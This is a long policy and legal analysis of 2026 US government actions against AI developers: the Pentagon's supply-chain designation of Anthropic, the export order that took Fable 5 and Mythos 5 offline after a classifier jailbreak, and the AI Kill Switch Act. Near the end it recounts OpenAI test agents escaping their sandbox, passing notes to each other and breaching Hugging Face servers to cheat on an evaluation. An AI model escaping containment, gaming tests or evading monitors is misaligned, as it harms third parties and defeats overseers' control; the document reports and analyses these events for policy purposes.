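Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that Section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth said less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.

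She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She found that the government had also violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She sided with the government on one point, agreeing that Anthropic had not shown that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

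The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed the decision to the failed negotiations.

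The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they interpret different statutes. Michael was therefore correct when he said after Lin's decision that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. But on the First Amendment, the courts examined largely the same events and reached opposite conclusions about why the government acted.

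On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

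### The government's case

The government holds that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. The practical worry is that a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to approve an exception. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

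That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but to justify a designation the government also had to show a risk of the kind the statutes describe, and its account of that risk changed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The limits on use exist only in the contract. Each update is a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

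The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted a broader form of this argument, that Anthropic can influence what the model will refuse to do because it trains the model. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Unlike a contract term, a trained refusal can stop an operation without anyone at the company deciding to intervene at the time.

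The argument is technically plausible, but the evidence for it was thin. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose internal workings users cannot fully inspect. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude every AI company it buys from. Anthropic differed from the others in its attitude to certain uses, which gives the Pentagon some reason to expect refusals in those areas and to test for them before deployment.

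### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that Congress meant these powers to be used against saboteurs. The text of Section 3252 strongly supports this. It refers to an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "maliciously introduce" something, which poorly describes a contractor who states its terms openly and offers to help the customer move to a competitor, as Amodei repeatedly did. The history also supports Anthropic's argument. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. Reuters found no other company publicly designated under the section, although the law does not require the Pentagon to publish designations.

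Whether FASCSA requires malicious intent is a closer question. The statute applies the word "maliciously" to only one act in its list, introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that the other acts need no bad motive. The majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", so that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes these words from the company's petition. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent. The word "otherwise" supports her reading because it ties manipulation to a list that begins with sabotage.

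The majority's strongest textual point is that the statute covers "any person", but that phrase defines only who can pose a risk, not what they must be likely to do. If controlling a product is enough, almost every software company that issues updates meets the definition. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a customer that hadn't paid its bills. The majority's reading has no obvious way to exclude that case, which is a serious weakness.

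Anthropic also relies on the government's conduct. Hegseth had considered using the DPA to compel the company to supply the military, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A product can be essential even if its supplier is unreliable, so the DPA threat does not quite contradict such a fear. But forcing a suspected saboteur to provide software for weapons systems would make little sense, and the email is even harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

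### Powers designed for foreign suppliers

Exclusion is easier to justify when a hostile government can give the supplier orders. The supplier's own intentions then matter much less. A company in China, for example, may have to obey the Chinese government whatever its managers want.

The Commerce Department has much wider power over such suppliers than the Pentagon does. Under its rules on information and communications technology and services, known as the ICTS rules, it may prohibit transactions in technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. The adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules are based on Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued under IEEPA in May 2019.

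An ICTS order can stop private sales as well as government purchases. In June 2024 the department used the rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. When the department reviews a particular transaction, it normally gives the parties an initial finding and 30 days to respond before it makes a final decision. Anthropic, an American company, would fall outside these rules unless a foreign adversary gained control of it.

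In principle, the ICTS rules could support a ban on DeepSeek's app and hosted service. The rules extend to technology that a Chinese company developed, so a ban might also cover copies of DeepSeek's published weights on American servers, but officials would have to find those copies to enforce it. DeepSeek might challenge a ban by invoking IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which helped persuade federal judges to block Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020.

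Governments have more often taken the simpler step of banning DeepSeek from their own devices. Texas did so in January 2025 and New York the next month, and two House members, one from each party, proposed a similar ban for federal devices. An employer can decide what runs on its own phones without first proving that a developer is hostile. The main concern was that the app sends users' data to China, which a device ban prevents on those devices. If an agency runs the published weights on its own isolated computers, no data leaves them, although the model could still contain hidden flaws.

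Congress can also write a broader boycott into law when it wants one. Section 889 of the defence law it passed in 2018 generally bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, even if the companies use it only in work unrelated to the government. In a social media post, Hegseth tried to impose a similar restriction on Anthropic's customers.

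In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Five weeks later the same court excused the lack of advance notice to Anthropic, citing the urgency created by the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. It also considered the missing steps harmless because Hegseth would have decided the same way. Anthropic now argues that this ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process.

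### Exclusion and dangerous models

A procurement ban protects the government's own systems, including weapons, from a supplier it does not trust and from hidden flaws in that supplier's models. The developer can still sell those models to everyone else, including people who want to misuse them. The ban does not give officials the right to test a model, order a repair or restrict access to the weights, and it cannot stop a model from misbehaving in the developer's own data centre. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used an export order instead.

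The ban can also deprive the government of a tool it needs for defence. In April, the month after the designations, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded that such cooperation undermined the designation, because it considered the work limited.

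The government's roles as customer and regulator conflict here. As a customer, the Pentagon wanted a model with fewer restrictions. An agency that enforces safety rules would normally want developers to find out what their models cannot do reliably and to restrict those uses. Anthropic did this for autonomous weapons, and its statements about the limits were used as evidence against it. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

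The conflict was sharpest for Michael, who negotiated the contract for the Pentagon and then wrote the assessment that Anthropic was a national security threat. Under the regulations for Section 3252, the under secretary for intelligence, who had no such role in the talks, should have written that assessment. Michael said his office had taken over the task for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulations.

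## The June 2026 export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon's designations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening, and Fable 5 did not return to the public until 1 July. The US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is still unclear whether the law allows this.

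### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to a select group since April, and that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

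Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

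Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the classifiers. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the order followed within about a day.

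Accounts of that day differ. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted by the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, mentions no such request and calls the affair a misunderstanding.

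The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. A customer later said in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

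### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use both models, but Anthropic could not quickly and reliably identify them among its users. Customers open an account with an email address and a registration form, as the R Street Institute points out, and can disguise their location with commercial software.

Knowing a user's location would not have been enough. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco is a foreign person under the EAR unless she has permanent residency, while an American in Toronto is not. A passport check would have wrongly excluded permanent residents. Business accounts would have been even harder to screen, because one customer may have thousands of employees or may have built the model into a product that other people use. Anthropic had 90 minutes and faced a threat of prosecution, so its safest course was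 to turn the models off for everyone.

The cyber defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Two days after the order, security specialists from companies including Nvidia and Adobe wrote to Lutnick asking the government to lift it. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120 signatures.

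### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly stayed out of the talks, which reportedly reduced friction. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

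The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Officials now approved whole organisations, so users' nationalities no longer had to be checked. For example, an approved electricity company could let a French engineer on its staff use Mythos 5.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, since Anthropic knew every organisation using Mythos 5 but could not know everyone using Fable 5. It also makes the original order harder to understand, because a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards revealed little about Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately supplied without some of them.

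On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after BIS evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

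Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay with approved American organisations, although Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. The company also published commitments of its own:

- to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models;
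- to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The two sides negotiated these terms privately, and BIS did not publish an explanation in the Federal Register, though it does so for many of its restrictions. Nobody has identified a penalty for breaking the terms, and Commerce's most obvious way to enforce them would be to send another letter.

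### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no technical details. Insurance Journal reported a broader worry in Washington that a foreign power might steal the weights. A licence requirement for customers would do little to prevent theft, because thieves would bypass it.

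Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had produced nothing new. When Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. Every model it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. If those results are right, a Chinese intelligence service without access to Fable 5 could still have used other models to do everything Amazon had demonstrated.

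These tests are the best evidence on either side, but Anthropic ran them itself. They compare what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 with what other models can do, while officials also had to consider what a more determined user might get by the same route. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The statement of 12 June also described only the discovery of known, minor flaws, and the exploit code first appeared in Anthropic's account of 30 June.

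Anthropic responded to the wider worry by saying that jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. A minor one gets through the safety margin and yields something probably harmless. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a "universal" one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. The company classed Amazon's finding as minor and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of pre-release testing by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others.

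Most of the available outside opinions support Anthropic. R Street reports that a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings said Amazon's researchers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". According to Anthropic, staff of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the department's own testers disagreed with its secretary, who had treated the safeguards as inadequate.

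The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. In the Pentagon dispute, litigation produced an administrative record, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim". No court examined a record of the June decision.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion by Anthropic's account and high by the government's. Using the scale would show where they disagreed, but someone both sides trust would still have to run the tests.

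### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by or for military intelligence in certain countries.

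The dispute over section 4817 is about whether Commerce must identify an emerging technology before imposing an interim control on it. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's slower identification process in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). If identification must come first, the order skipped a required step. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for dangers that cannot wait, but that reading would allow it to restrict almost any new technology by letter and leave the process for later.

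Section 744.22 better fits the stated fear of foreign spies, but the order is much broader than the section. It covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick restricted every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that is-informed letters normally concern sales to specific counterparties. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its finding, but know of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

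The risk of diversion is a fair reason to cover anonymous customers worldwide, but it does not explain why Britain's AI Security Institute or Anthropic's own researchers needed a licence. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Germany under a German name, so a rule limited to users in China would be easy to evade.

### What did the order control?

Both grounds require an export or transfer of something the law covers. Lutnick named the models themselves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this could be read as a control on the weights, on dangerous answers, or on any use of the running model.

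A control on weights is the easiest to defend, because weights are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so the control would mainly have affected foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them. Rozenshtein warns that this could keep away the researchers needed to repair the model. BIS's unenforced control on closed weights would not have supported this order either, because it exempted American companies' permanent employees and did not restrict the use of a hosted model.

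The government feared dangerous answers. An answer with information necessary to develop or use a controlled cyberattack tool may be controlled technology, and the user clearly receives it. But on this theory, Commerce would have had to specify which answers it meant. Under the June order, a foreigner needed a licence to use Fable 5 whether they asked for a bread recipe or exploit code.

Rozenshtein thinks a total ban could be justified on this ground only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The Harvard Law Review essay adds the textual objection that an answer nobody has yet requested gives at most potential access to technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

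The third reading fits the order's wording best, but it is also the hardest to defend, because a user sends a prompt and receives a reply without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. Commerce might argue that a user can still extract the model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from it.

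Distillation may be more practical than that kind of reconstruction, since US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale, but it needs a huge number of answers from the model. The risk would justify limits on bulk use or checks on suspicious accounts, but hardly cutting off a lawyer in Toronto who asks 20 questions a day.

Treating access as a release could also put Fable 5 outside the EAR, which excludes published software. The essay considers this a plausible defense for Anthropic. Answering users' questions was an export only if using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, and in that case a model offered to the general public may count as published. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what users may do with the answers, so the model was never freely available. Mythos 5 would not qualify for the exclusion in any case, because only selected partners could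 use it.

### BIS's own advice on remote software

For 17 years BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely did not normally need a licence. It gave this advice in three opinions:

| Date | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Is renting out computing capacity an export? | No, unless the provider also sends the user controlled software or technology |
| January 2011 | Does a cloud provider need licences for its foreign IT staff? | No, because the provider is not the exporter |
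| November 2014 | Does the 2009 advice cover software that customers use online without downloading it? | Yes |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) was responding to a company whose customers stored data or ran programs on its machines. BSA (2023), a trade group for software companies, quotes the bureau's reason, which was that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The summary by DeButts (2014), at the law firm DLA Piper, includes the important condition that the provider must not export anything controlled. Burns (2013) summarizes the 2011 opinion.

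The last opinion concerns the service most like a hosted AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) described an online shop whose customers used a program's full features in the cloud without downloading it, a description that would fit Fable 5 with little change.

Commerce could rely on two differences. A customer in 2009 rented a machine to process his own data, whereas a user of Fable 5 may receive technical information he did not have before. Anthropic also made the model, so the 2011 reasoning about cloud providers does not clearly protect its foreign researchers when they handle the weights. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of situations. These differences would support a control on weights or on particular answers, but they do not make every reply from a hosted model an export.

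BIS can change its advice, but it had not withdrawn these opinions, and all three were still on its website after the June order, according to the Mayer Brown lawyers. A company selling an online security tool to foreign customers that summer could conclude from the published advice that it needed no licence, and from the Anthropic letter that it might need one. The House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act in January is some evidence against Commerce's reading, though a later bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

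### Legion's lawsuit and the major questions doctrine

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but Legion LegalTech did. The company, based in San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that some of its developers, who are Canadians working in Canada, lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June the company filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to block enforcement in the meantime.

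Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion described Fable 5 and its answers as "informational materials" and relied on IEEPA's exemption for such materials, which also limits ECRA's provision on emerging technology.

Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear rather than general words when it gives the executive power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

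The tariff ruling helps a challenger because it shows that invoking emergency powers does not by itself exempt the president from the doctrine. The June order was also plainly important. It took offline a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the same reasoning would let BIS require a license for every hosted model in the country.

Commerce would have had two decent replies. First, ECRA expressly authorises controls on emerging technology, so Congress did give BIS some power in this field. Second, the letter affected two models from one company for 18 days, which is much narrower than a general licensing system. The doctrine would be a greater threat to a published rule on all frontier models. Legion might not have needed the doctrine, since it could have won by showing that using a hosted model is not an export.

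No judge ruled on these issues. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he sued partly because the government might do the same to another company, "like OpenAI". The withdrawal solved Legion's immediate problem but did not rule that out.

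### Was the order a last resort?

The case for the order rests on speed and the lack of alternatives. A credible company had warned officials about a model with exceptional hacking ability. Executive Order 14409 relied on voluntary cooperation, and if Sacks is right, Anthropic had just declined to cooperate. No statute clearly let an agency order a repair. A successful technique can spread online within hours, and Anthropic could switch the models back on later if the alarm proved false. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, summarizes the argument as stopping the deemed export first and judging the technical merits later.

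Other existing powers would have been no better. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that Executive Order 13873, the basis of the ICTS rules, targets imports, not exports. Sanctions can reach cloud services, but the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly on a Friday afternoon, but a less convincing one of what followed. Anthropic's staff were at the Commerce Department by Monday, and officials could have exempted the known users of Mythos 5 that week, but they took until 26 June. Urgency also did not require officials to withhold their specific concern from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence on the first day.

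R Street correctly objects that an American could always pass Fable 5's answers to a foreigner. Its claim that export controls work only where there is something physical to track goes too far. A hosted model is easier to cut off than a shipment of chips, as Anthropic showed within hours, but export law could not cut off the right people.

The institute's complaint about selective enforcement is stronger. Commerce placed no similar control on GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could produce the same results, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he had already blacklisted. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later, but the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution. R Street also expects foreign governments to conclude that they should build their own AI or buy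 it elsewhere if Washington can withdraw American models without explanation.

### What the critics would put in its place

Few critics want to deny the government this power altogether. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Rozenshtein, who found the legal basis at least plausible, also wants Congress to write the standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. As a smaller step, the Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the government.

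The Atlantic Council proposes three reforms. First, Commerce should publish its criteria for restricting a model, including the capabilities that trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would later turn these into law. Second, CAISI should evaluate models, and BIS should restrict one only after CAISI issues a written finding. CAISI would need more money and a confirmed director. Third, an emergency order against a widely used model should require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order should expire after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence.

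Requiring a finding from CAISI might have prevented the June order, given what Anthropic says its testers concluded. The proposed standard of proof is a weaker part of the plan. If harm must be "ongoing", officials would have to wait for an attack before withdrawing a model that made one likely. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, which ended after 18 days. The proposal also acknowledges that companies may tell CAISI less if their disclosures can lead to a ban, so it would not let the threshold for review depend on what they volunteer.

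Rasser's plan is better at keeping the remedy proportionate. A new agency, built around CAISI, could hold a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, with a written decision due within 30 days. The agency might respond to a narrow jailbreak by requiring a fix and closer monitoring, with harsher measures for more serious findings. Under this plan, Anthropic could have trained its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, perhaps with more of its security functions turned off.

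## Emergency shutdown orders and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned to the public, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. An export order like the one against Anthropic would have been little use, because the agents were working for OpenAI, not a foreign customer. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model, but it probably would not have covered the breach.

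### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents, copies of a model equipped with software tools, worked in a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

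The sandbox gave the agents access to an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training runs discovered in May that they could use the service to leave one another notes and reach the internet. By 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks had found new ways to do both. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, found its users' login credentials exposed online, and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. From 11 to 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

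The agents were trying to cheat on a test that may have included impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes were among those 198.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction that recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

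OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Responders traced a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. When the agents' activity crashed the software service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. On 19 July another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own network, led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day.

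OpenAI had a working off switch and could have stopped the run on 27 June, but its staff did not think the alert was serious enough. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also believes that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tested the system on a case it already understood.

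### What the bill would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, applies to large commercial systems. A system counts if developing it took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 139 days.

The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to update these definitions and would revise them every year.

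Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop "inference", the computation that produces a model's answers;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the secretary identifies as risky;
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident, but it could decide against them. These measures could include slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

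The secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", and there are four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
3. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

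Once an incident has occurred, the procedure is as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | Company | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Order a restriction or shutdown | Secretary | None |
| Preserve the weights and operating records, notify users, confirm compliance | Company | As soon as practicable |
| Verify compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review | Department | None |
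| Ask for reconsideration | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Answer the request | Secretary | Five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Seek review in the D.C. Circuit | Company | 60 days after the order |

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no shutdown button and no direct access to the company's servers. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

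A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. The larger fine would soon ruin a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. For a company with $73 billion in annual revenue, or $200 million a day, the same fine would equal a tenth of revenue. The attorney general's power to seek a court order would probably matter more than the fine against a company of that size.

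The bill also excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of finding it. This exception is sensible for paperwork and minor faults, but it could also cover a defect that makes a shutdown system fail in an emergency, because the bill doesn't exclude that case.

### What shutting down a model involves

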